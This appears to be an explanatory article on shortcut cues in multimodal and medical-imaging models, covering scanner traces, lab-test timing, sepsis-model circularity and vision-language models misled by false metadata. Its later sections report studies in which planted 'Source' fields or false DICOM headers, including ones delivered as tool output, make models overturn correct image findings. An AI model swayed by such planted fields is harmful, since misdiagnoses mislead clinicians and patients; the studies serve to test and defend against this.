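# Shortcut cues in the auxiliary inputs of multimodal models

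## What a shortcut through an auxiliary input is

A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, such as an image with text or a video with its sound. One typical task is sarcasm detection, in which the model classifies a clip of someone speaking as sarcastic or sincere. Much of the data comes from sitcoms with canned laughter, which in the MUStARD++ dataset often follows a sarcastic line and rarely a sincere one. In *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) cut off the laughter by trimming each clip to run from its first spoken word to its last, then compared a speech model's results on the two versions. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 63.0%, and F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 73.5 to 43.6. The trimming also removed anything else before or after the words, so the laughter may not explain the whole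 drop, but there is no other obvious cause in the removed seconds.

The laughter is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in the available data but is not the evidence the task is meant to test. A shortcut may stop predicting the answer in other data, such as conversations outside a sitcom, which have no laugh track. The laughter reaches the model through an *auxiliary channel*, which is any input, or part of one, that accompanies the main evidence. Other auxiliary channels include metadata (data about how a record was made, such as the scanner model or the date), device traces, marks on an image and surrounding text.

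A shortcut often arises from a *confounder*, a variable associated with both the input and the answer that creates a correlation between them. For example, if a hospital receives the sickest patients and also owns an unusual scanner, the look of its images will be correlated with disease, even though the scanner doesn't cause disease. The confounder is the hospital, but machine-learning papers often use the word for the cue itself, which here is the scanner's trace in the image. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to standardize the field's vocabulary, recommends keeping the word for the causal sense. The distinction matters in practice because removing the scanner's trace from every image would not change which patients are referred to the hospital.

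Shortcuts cause harm under *distribution shift*, a change between training and use in how often cues and answers occur together. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses this idea to define shortcut learning. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning is reliance on the spurious part. This definition is a little too narrow because it covers cases where the link between the spurious part and the answer disappears, but not the worse cases where the link reverses.

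Research on this subject often uses the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

The idea is older than machine learning. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, and a commission of experts vouched for him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the investigator Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer. Hans failed, because he had been reading the questioner's posture.

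Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a line of text crediting the photo's source. The researchers drew heatmaps showing how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. For one classifier of an older design, the heatmap highlighted the tag rather than the horse. Removing the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy had not revealed the problem because the test photographs had tags too.

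*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many such failures under the term "shortcuts", which it defined as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task by using at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or location. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer matched shape. All three rules pass a test set drawn at random from the same data, so the test results can't be used to identify which rule the network learned. The people who set the task expect the network to use shape,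 but nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended rule.

*Model Science* (2025) also reports Clever Hans behaviour in models that learn without labels. *PragMatch* (2026) collects cases from vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text) and traces the cues to both habits of wording and image backgrounds.

### How a cue gets in

The most visible route for a shortcut is a field that somebody supplies on purpose, such as the scanner model, the ordering department or the time of a test, in a column next to the image. Deleting the column may not remove the information, because the device that took the picture can leave an invisible trace in the pixels. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) could identify the scanner model from the radiograph alone with an AUC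 of 1.00.

Other cues are plainly visible, but people overlook them. The source tag on the horse photographs is one, and an arrow or a ruler in a medical image can be another. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that recognised individual hospital systems, for example by a metal token that appeared on the X-ray. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the detector could predict it reasonably well without having learned much about the disease.

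Text that comes with an image or a recording can also provide a shortcut, whether it is a clinical note, the wording of a question or the list of possible answers. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 omni-modal models, which handle text, images and sound together, on the text alone. They scored on average 16 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing. With all the inputs, they scored roughly 45 to 55 points above guessing, so the text alone accounted for about a third of that margin.

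Finally, the cue can come from another sensor. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) swapped the soundtracks of music clips, so that a cello could be on screen while a trumpet played, and then asked omni-modal models about the sound. In both model families they tested, the picture influenced the answer about as much as the sound did.

### Present, decodable, relied on

It takes separate evidence to show that a cue is present, that a model can decode it, and that the model relies on it. People often treat these three claims as one.

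Whether a shortcut is present depends only on the data, so it can be checked without a model. In the sarcasm dataset, Wang and colleagues looked at labels for the emotion a speaker shows and the emotion the speaker feels. Whether the two labels differ correlates with sarcasm at phi = 0.94, where phi measures the association between two yes-or-no variables and runs from −1 to 1. A model that received those labels could do nearly the whole task by comparing them, but the correlation doesn't show whether any particular model does so.

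*Decodability* is how well one can predict a cue from an input or from a model's internal representation. The usual test freezes a trained model and replaces its last layer with a new one trained to predict the cue. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, explain that this test can succeed even if the model doesn't use the cue. For example, a network that sorts objects by colour may have internal features that also separate shapes. A new last layer will then predict shape perfectly, although the network doesn't use shape to sort by colour. They compare the test to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, since a negative result rules out use of the cue but a positive result doesn't establish it. They were criticising an earlier study that had recovered patients' race from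 chest X-ray models and concluded that such models were likely to use it.

*Reliance* is how much a model's answers change when someone removes or alters the cue and holds everything else fixed. Ma and Lin write down what zero reliance would require. Let *Q* be the question, *M* the inputs that the question designates (the audio, for a question about sound) and *N* all the other inputs. Then the probabilities over answers *A* must satisfy

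p(A | Q, M, N) = p(A | Q, M, N′) for every possible N′.

Accuracy on ordinary clips cannot verify that a model uses the right input, because the picture and the sound usually support the same answer, so the model can answer correctly using the wrong one.

The horse photographs separate presence from reliance. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a deep neural network that they had fine-tuned on the same pictures. Its heatmaps pointed at horse and rider, and cutting out the tag left its decision virtually unchanged. So the same cue sat in the same data, both models scored well, and only one of them depended on it. (The deep network had a shortcut of its own: for aeroplanes it used the plain blue padding at the edges of the image.)

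Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) give the clearest figures on how decodability differs from reliance, in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained chest X-ray models to detect effusion, fluid around the lungs, on two versions of a dataset. One version balanced the ages of patients with and without effusion. For the other, they dropped examples until the two groups' average ages differed by 11 years. They then compared models that encoded age equally strongly, meaning that a new last layer could predict it to within about nine years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age with the balanced training data and by 47% with the skewed data. A decodability test would not have distinguished the two sets of models. The performance gap is also only an indirect sign of reliance. In another of their experiments, an acne classifier had a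 gap of up to 53% per decade, but varying how strongly it encoded age did not significantly change that gap, so the gap probably had another cause.

### When the same cue is legitimate

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. Doctors insert a chest tube to drain the air around a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax), so a tube on an X-ray is excellent evidence that the patient has, or recently had, that condition. Software that checks tube placement needs to look at the tube, but the tube is no help in finding untreated collapsed lungs, because those patients don't have one. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo et al., 2026) lists chest tubes used as proxies for pneumothorax among the documented shortcuts in medical imaging. In Ma and Lin's cello example, the same picture of a cello is proper evidence when the question is whether there is a cello in the video, but a shortcut when the question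 is whether there is a cello sound.

It is harder to say whether using a patient's age is a shortcut, because age changes the risk of many diseases and a diagnosis that ignored it could be worse. Brown and colleagues therefore call an effect of age a shortcut only when it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Using age can be sound if older patients have more effusions in the population where the model will be used, but if the training archive just happens to contain old sick people and young healthy ones, the model has learned a pattern specific to that archive.

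*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly separates correlations by origin. Some are world-induced, such as the correlation between waterbirds and water, which exists because waterbirds spend their time near water. Others are sampling-induced and come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a signature. The survey treats both kinds as spurious if the task is to recognise the bird by its body. If the task is instead to classify birds by habitat, the water becomes the evidence and the bird's features become the spurious cue.

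These two positions do not quite agree. Brown and colleagues can accept a correlation if it is stable and useful, while the survey judges it by the intention behind the task. The intention seems the better guide when a person will combine the model's output with other facts. If a doctor already considers the patient's age, and then adds the score of an "image" model that also used age without the doctor knowing, the doctor counts age twice.

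### A worked example with two sites

Suppose two hospitals pool their scans to train a disease detector. Site A contributes 450 sick and 50 healthy patients, site B 50 sick and 450 healthy. Each site has its own scanner, and the model can tell which scanner took an image. The correlation between site and disease is

phi = (450 × 450 − 50 × 50) / (500 × 500) = 0.8.

The images also show a true sign of the disease in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, at both sites. A model that used only this sign would be right for 80% of patients, while one that called everyone at site A sick and everyone at site B healthy would be right for 90%.

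The best predictor that uses both the scanner and the sign starts from even odds, because half the patients are sick. It multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, which is how much more often that evidence occurs among the sick than among the healthy. The ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the site A scanner and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the sign. Site and sign are independent given disease status, so the ratios multiply and their logarithms add. Scanner A adds ln 9 (about 2.20) and scanner B subtracts it. The sign adds ln 4 (about 1.39) if present and subtracts it if absent. The predictor outputs "sick" if the total is above zero.

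| Scanner | Sign | Log-odds of disease | Sick patients | Healthy patients | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | ln 9 + ln 4 = 3.58 | 360 | 10 | sick |
| A | absent | ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81 | 90 | 40 | sick |
| B | present | −ln 9 + ln 4 = −0.81 | 40 | 90 | healthy |
| B | absent | −ln 9 − ln 4 = −3.58 | 10 | 360 | healthy |

The scanner and the sign conflict in 260 patients; the scanner is right for 180 of them and the sign for 80. The most accurate rule therefore always follows the scanner, so adding the image leaves accuracy at 90%. The sign does refine the probabilities, since a site A patient is 97% likely to be sick if the sign is present and 69% likely if it is absent. AUC depends on how patients are ranked, so it rises from 0.90 with the scanner alone to 0.95 with both.

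The same model's accuracy changes with the mix of patients. A rule that calls everyone at site A sick is right half the time if each site sees as many sick people as healthy ones, and right for one patient in ten if the sites swap their proportions of sick patients.

| Link between site and disease | Accuracy of the combined model | AUC of the combined model | Accuracy of the sign alone |
|---|---|---|---|
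| As in training (phi = 0.8) | 90% | 0.95 | 80% |
| None (phi = 0) | 50% | 0.65 | 80% |
| Reversed (phi = −0.8) | 10% | 0.15 | 80% |

Holding back a random tenth of the original patients as a test set would not have revealed any of this, because those patients come from the same two sites in about the same proportions. The model would again score about 90%. However, a sign that was right more than 90% of the time would outweigh the scanner, so a shortcut affects predictions most where the real evidence is weak.

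In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) ran nearly the same experiment on trained networks, using colour instead of the scanner. They labelled images of handwritten digits so that the digit's shape gave the right answer 75% of the time. Then they coloured each image red or green, so that colour was right 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. An ordinarily trained network reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data, but only 17.1% on test data where colour was right 10% of the time, so shape had kept only a little influence. A network trained on the same digits in grey scored 73.0%.

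In both examples the shortcut predicts the answer better than the real evidence does, so relying on it is statistically correct as long as nothing shifts. Networks can also follow a shortcut that predicts the answer less well. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Because even an ideal classifier makes some use of a correlated cue, they measured only the reliance beyond that. In synthetic data with a core cue that was right 90% of the time, networks could prefer a less accurate shortcut if its signal was strong enough. An image classifier did the same when the shortcut was the larger object in the picture. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and more layers increased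 it. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) finds that standard training favors shortcuts even when the data contain a feature that determines the answer perfectly. The log-odds sum therefore understates the risk, because a network can favor a scanner trace that is easy to extract over an image sign that is right more often.

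## Metadata and timestamps supplied as inputs

*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) lists five relevant times for a single laboratory result: when the clinician ordered the test, when the collection was due, when the nurse took the sample, and when the preliminary and final results became available. None of these times affects the patient's health, but the time of the order often depends on how worried the clinician was.

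### How suspicion gets into the record

Staff take most blood samples on a ward in the early morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds three or four hours later. A patient who suddenly looks worse may get a test at any hour, so a test at an odd time suggests that somebody was concerned. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms in the body, describes how this can mislead researchers. Glucose levels in the records of critically ill patients varied over 24 hours, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the pattern to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

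Imaging records similarly reflect what doctors suspect. A doctor who suspects a fracture can mark the order as a priority, and the patient's department helps determine which machine takes the picture.

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) tested how well the timing of laboratory tests predicts survival. The study used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006, and predicted from each of 272 laboratory tests whether a patient would be alive three years later. For patients who had had the same test twice, one model was given the two results, and another was given the hour and weekday of each order and the time between them. Both models were also given the patient's age, sex and race. For 174 tests, the results or the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of those (68%) the timing predicted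 survival better than the results did.

The paper's main example is the white blood cell count. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even if their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). The time since the previous test had a larger effect. Of patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, 78.9% survived, compared with more than 95% of those with an abnormal count and no test in the year before. Doctors rarely repeat a blood count within a day, or order one at 4 am, unless they think the patient is ill.

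Whether a test was ordered at all was also significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Usually the patients who had the test were more likely to die, but for 22 tests they were less likely to. These included cholesterol tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A missing value can therefore be a cue. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) predicted bloodstream infections linked to central lines (catheters in large veins) at a Belgian hospital. Adding a marker for whether a value was missing generally worked better than the more elaborate methods of estimating the value.

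The figure of 118 out of 174 is easy to over-interpret. Much of timing's advantage came from the interval between tests, which was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests that had enough repeats to analyse. When Agniel and colleagues used one test per patient, which removed the interval, results and timing did about equally well: the result (or its high or low flag) was the best single predictor for 126 tests, and the hour or weekday for 118. The hour is also partly a proxy for whether the patient was hospitalised, although controlling for that explained only some of its association with survival. The models were also deliberately simple. Each used one kind of test, whereas a doctor sees the whole chart, so the study doesn't show that timing predicts survival better than everything known about a patient's body.

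Agniel and colleagues regard these timing effects as signal, not contamination that researchers should strip out, provided the analyst models the ordering process openly. An order at 4 am reflects the physician's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, much of which the record doesn't state anywhere else. For 127 of the 210 tests, a model with both the timing and the results did better than a model with only one of them. Without the timing, a normal count at 4 am and a normal count at 4 pm look like the same finding.

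### Hip fractures and hospital process

A table of laboratory data stores the time of a test and its result in separate columns, so a researcher can study one without the other, but such information is harder to separate in an image. Badgeley and colleagues could identify the scanner from a radiograph, and they also studied what happens when a model receives the hospital's records directly. They collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. About 3% of the images had a reported fracture. The researchers also extracted five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about the hospital process, such as the scanner, the department, the date, the priority of the order and the waiting times.

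Their image models predicted all 20 variables, including the fracture itself, better than chance. The scanner's model was the easiest to predict. The AUC for whether the order was a priority was 0.79, about the same as the 0.78 for fracture. These AUCs measure how well each variable can be decoded from the images, but don't show which variables the fracture model relied on.

The supplied metadata predicted fracture better than the image did. A model given only hospital-process data known when the radiograph was taken reached an AUC of 0.89 for hip fracture, while patient data alone gave 0.79. Adding the image to the process data brought no improvement. The best model, which used all the inputs, reached 0.91.

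Badgeley and colleagues then asked how much of the image model's 0.78 came from the fracture itself. They used *matched test sets*, in which the positive and negative cases are alike on the suspected cues. Each set paired each of the same 207 fracture images from the test data with the most similar non-fracture image they could find, and each successive set used a stricter definition of similarity.

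| Variables used to match fracture and non-fracture images | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

Only the comparison patients changed; the model and its input stayed the same. Once those patients had the same profile as the fracture patients, the model's performance was indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had apparently learned to recognise the kinds of patient and visit associated with fractures. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this, which is worrying because studies that match patients at all may match only on those two variables.

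The researchers shrank each radiograph to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced the network's output to ten numbers per image, a process that could easily lose a thin fracture line. The training data contained only 572 images with fractures, and a language program had inferred the labels from doctors' notes. This model's results therefore don't show that X-ray models in general can't detect fractures.

In the same paper, Badgeley and colleagues applied this procedure to the predictions of another hip-fracture detector, built by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 when the test set was fully matched instead of random. This test was easier to pass because the Australian data had fewer variables to match on, and some unrecorded feature of the hospital's routine may have helped the model. But such a feature probably could not raise the AUC to 0.99 unless it predicted the diagnosis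 almost perfectly.

Badgeley and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Gale's team had twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed fractures. All the patients came from emergency departments, so there was probably less variety in how they reached the scanner. People had at least partly checked the labels. Gale's system also used one network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it, then passed the cropped image to a second network at 1024 by 1024 pixels. Cropping removes the edges of the radiograph, where marks unrelated to the body often appear. Because all these factors differed together, nobody can say which mattered most, but the overall result fits the arithmetic of the two-site example, in which a strong enough sign of disease outweighs the scanner cue.

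### When process data are sound and when they are circular

Some fields are never legitimate inputs because they don't yet exist when the model has to make its prediction. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model meant to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data. An earlier version also received the total length of each stay, which nobody knows until discharge. Longer stays were associated with death, so the field gave the model information about the outcome. The researchers removed it and replaced all their earlier results. Checking when each value became available can catch this kind of leakage.

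A test that a doctor orders on suspicion will pass a timing check, because the order is already in the record when the model runs. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, therefore separate reliance on clinicians' suspicions from the use of information recorded too late. The order exists only because a clinician has already noticed something, so a model meant to detect problems before clinicians do will lack its best input in the cases where it has to do so.

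Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model can predict patient risk from clinicians' actions. They trained it on 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals, using demographics, admission details and the first day's charges. The charges list which tests and drugs a patient received, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. The table compares this model with a published one that used full medical records.

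| Outcome | AUC from charges and admission data | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The two models used data from different patients, so the gaps between their scores are approximate. Similar scores also don't prove that the full-record model relied on doctors' behaviour, since it could have made the same predictions from the patients' physiology. But the comparison does provide a baseline, because a model meant to guide doctors should predict better than one can from the doctors' own behaviour. Even an AUC of 0.89 for mortality would not beat that baseline.

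Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how such a model could confuse its user. A doctor might order a test because she fears a dangerous condition. The test comes back normal and she rules the condition out, but the model still reports a high risk because she ordered the test. She may then order more tests to find the reason for the high risk. These orders become new inputs to the model, but they differ from the orders in the training data because the model's own output prompted them.

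The most direct measurements come from models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital record software, sells one. Yang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an early version had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

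The updated version does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four sites, and 0.80 to 0.90 when it counts only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. When the model was right, it was ahead of clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, most cut-offs made little or no difference, but under one definition of sepsis the AUC fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order.

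Circularity varies from model to model, so it has to be measured. The measurement is imperfect, because cutting off the later predictions also changes which patients and hours count, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading the drop as the exact contribution of clinical judgment. An early cut-off also doesn't remove all of that judgment, since a worried nurse may take a patient's blood pressure more often well before anyone orders a test.

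Process data are more reliable when the model is used in the hospital where it was trained and the routine there doesn't change. Agniel and colleagues say that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at their two hospitals, and that such models need updating as practice changes. For example, if a hospital that used to order lactate tests only when someone suspected sepsis starts testing every emergency patient, a model trained on the old records will flag patients with sprained ankles for sepsis.

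Whether these cues are a problem also depends on what the model is for. A manager who wants to know how many staff a ward will need next week needn't care whether the forecast comes from physiology or from doctors' orders, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend their kind of model for such planning. Badgeley and colleagues make a similar distinction in radiology. A program that makes the decision by itself can benefit from process variables, but a radiologist who receives an "image" score may count the same facts twice, as in the earlier example of age. When they simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient data as if the two were independent, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but double counting can also make probabilities too extreme, which AUC doesn't measure.

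Some researchers use the clinician's suspicion on purpose. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* describes CONCERN, a model that looks for signs of nurses' worry in how they document a patient and shows its warning to the whole care team. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* points out that nurses can find it hard to justify a concern that the vital signs don't yet support. CONCERN is openly based on clinicians' concern, and the doctor who reads the warning may not have known that the nurse was worried. The same signal would be circular if the hospital presented it to that nurse as an independent opinion.

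### Record fields given to vision-language models

The models above learned from hospital data that certain fields go with certain outcomes. A vision-language model can react to a field without being trained on such data, because it processes the field as text and has already learned what the words mean. Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Text Over Image* by asking models to classify medical images as real or synthetic. They took 1,200 real chest X-rays and skin photographs from three collections and used an image generator to make an altered copy of each, for example with a different disease. Each image stayed fixed while the researchers changed only the "Source" field in its accompanying record. They set the field to a hospital's name, a note that AI had preprocessed the image, or a note that Nano Banana, Google's image generator, had edited it.

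Across 17 models, the Nano Banana label cut accuracy on authentic images by an average of 61.1 percentage points. On one set of chest X-rays, the accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, fell from 97.6% to 0.0%. Some Gemini models also fell to nearly zero, while a few others, such as FakeVLM, were less affected. The larger Qwen3-VL model's accuracy collapsed on all three collections, but the smaller model was much more robust. The vaguer label about AI preprocessing also reduced accuracy, but by less.

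The Nano Banana label raised the detection rate on fake images by about 60 percentage points. Tests using only correctly labelled files would have made the models look like excellent detectors, although most were poor at spotting fakes from the image. The hospital label had little effect on how the models classified authentic images. However, the models had caught relatively few fakes without a source field, and adding the hospital label made them misclassify 46% to 75% of those as real, depending on the collection.

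It is debatable how much of this is a mistake. The prompt asked for a verdict that weighed all the evidence, and a record stating that an image generator edited the file is good evidence that it did. A forensic examiner would take it seriously too. The experiment therefore measures reliance on metadata cleanly, but the accuracy figures depend on the researchers' decision to attach false labels to authentic images. Still, a model that is right about 97.6% of the images without the false labels and wrong about all of them with the labels is giving the metadata too much weight, because the picture no longer affects its answer. Relying on the preprocessing label is also harder to defend, since software can clean up a genuine scan.

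Telling the model to ignore the field mostly failed. Among the images that MedGemma-27B got wrong because of the label, this instruction corrected 1.8% of the skin photographs and 17.2% and 28.3% of the two sets of X-rays. Withholding the whole record corrected 92% to 97%. A procedure from Chiu and colleagues corrected 99% to 100%. It replaces suspicious fields with "Unknown", checks whether the answer changes, and compares the answer with one based on the image alone. They tried it only on cases where the label had misled the model, so we don't know how much accuracy it loses when the label is true.

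The timing of the metadata can matter as much as its content. In *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, Avelar (2026) gave models pairs of chest CT series that should cover the same stretch of the body. In 180 of the 240 cases, one or both series had missing or displaced slices. The scan's geometry determined the correct answer unambiguously. The models also received a false summary of the DICOM header, the block of metadata in a medical image file, stating that the coverage was complete.

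Avelar counted how often this header made a model reverse its correct finding of a defect from the image. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 2% of the time when it saw the image and header together, but 91% of the time when it answered from the image first and then received the header. The rate rose from 43% to 100% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-VL and from zero to 21% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Haiku often rejected scans in general, including 55% of the complete pairs when it saw only the image, but the pattern held when Avelar kept only the defects whose intact version the model had accepted.

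Pressure to reconsider doesn't explain this, since a neutral request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals. When the two Claude models saw the false header first and the image second, they corrected at least 98% of the errors the header had caused, so they followed whichever source came last. This is a problem for software agents, which may interpret a scan before fetching the record. When the header arrived as the output of a tool, it still overturned 52% to 99% of correct detections, depending on the model and the image layout.

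A warning helped in Avelar's study, unlike in Chiu and colleagues' experiment. The model was told in one sentence that the header might be wrong and that it should trust the image if the two disagreed. This cut the reversals after a first answer to 9% or less. The wording may explain the different results, since Avelar's warning told the model what to rely on instead, but the two studies also used different models and tasks. The warning worked in only one direction. When the header falsely reported that a complete scan was truncated, Haiku still followed it in 95% to 96% of cases.

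## Scanner and camera traces hidden in the pixels

Scanners and cameras leave traces in the image itself, so a cue can remain there after its metadata field is deleted.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia detectors on the first two and kept Indiana as an outside test. (This is the detector that Geirhos and colleagues cited.) A separate network, trained to recognise the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The hospital was a strong cue for the pneumonia label because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had that label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Part of that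 gap arose because a Mount Sinai report counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

A pneumonia model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on a pooled test set. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients, about the same as models trained and tested at a single hospital (0.802 and 0.750). The pooled figure is higher because AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and in roughly three-quarters of these pairs the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

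Recognising the hospital probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A model trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that NIH patients rarely had pneumonia, yet it scored 0.862 on the pooled set, perhaps because Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker in general. To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues ran a second experiment with five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

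| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did on new patients from the same hospitals and the worse it did elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but they all fit this pattern.

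### Why the trace survives

The network could identify the hospital without the metal tokens on the X-rays. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that the network was picking up differences in how the hospitals acquire, process and compress images.

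Capturing and processing an image affects the whole picture. Sensors add noise, and software sharpens edges and adjusts contrast. Resizing computes new pixels from their neighbours, which changes how similar adjacent pixels are. JPEG compression divides the image into small blocks and rounds off fine detail, more coarsely at lower quality settings. A person still sees the same lungs or cat, but a network can learn the statistical pattern that each step leaves.

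The trace can also differ between departments of one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with the colours inverted, so air looked white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for this hospital alone could have used the machine as a shortcut.

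Giving all the files the same format does not undo the processing that the images went through earlier. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four public collections, saved them all with the same JPEG compression and at the same size, cropped them to the lungs, and covered the top corners, where markers usually appear. Their best network still identified the right collection 99.28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they kept only the heart and lung tissue, it scored 98.96%.

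However, these scores also reflect differences other than device traces. Dack and Dai replaced each X-ray with a drawing of its organs' outlines, one pixel wide, and the network was still right 88.6% of the time. An outline contains no sensor noise, so the collections must also differ in their patients, how the patients were positioned, or how the drawing software handled the images. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) also built a nearly perfect source classifier for these four collections and noted that some images contain text markers.

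### Four machines of the same model

Researchers can separate the effects of the machine from those of the hospital by comparing several machines of the same type. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) did this for photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue emits when it absorbs the light. They compared four machines of the same model, the MSOT Acuity Echo, and found that each had a "fingerprint" with several components.

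| Source of the trace | What differed between machines |
|---|---|
| Membrane of the probe | Strength of its signal relative to the noise |
| Ultrasound sensors | Level of thermal noise |
| Laser | Energy emitted at each wavelength |
| Electromagnetic interference | Ring-shaped noise in device 1 but not in device 2 |
| Faulty sensors | Streaks from four broken sensors in device 1, and from sensors that responded too early in device 2 |

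The researchers measured the first three components by imaging a water tank with devices 2, 3 and 4. They saw the other two components in images of people's calves from devices 1 and 2, the only devices they used in the later experiments.

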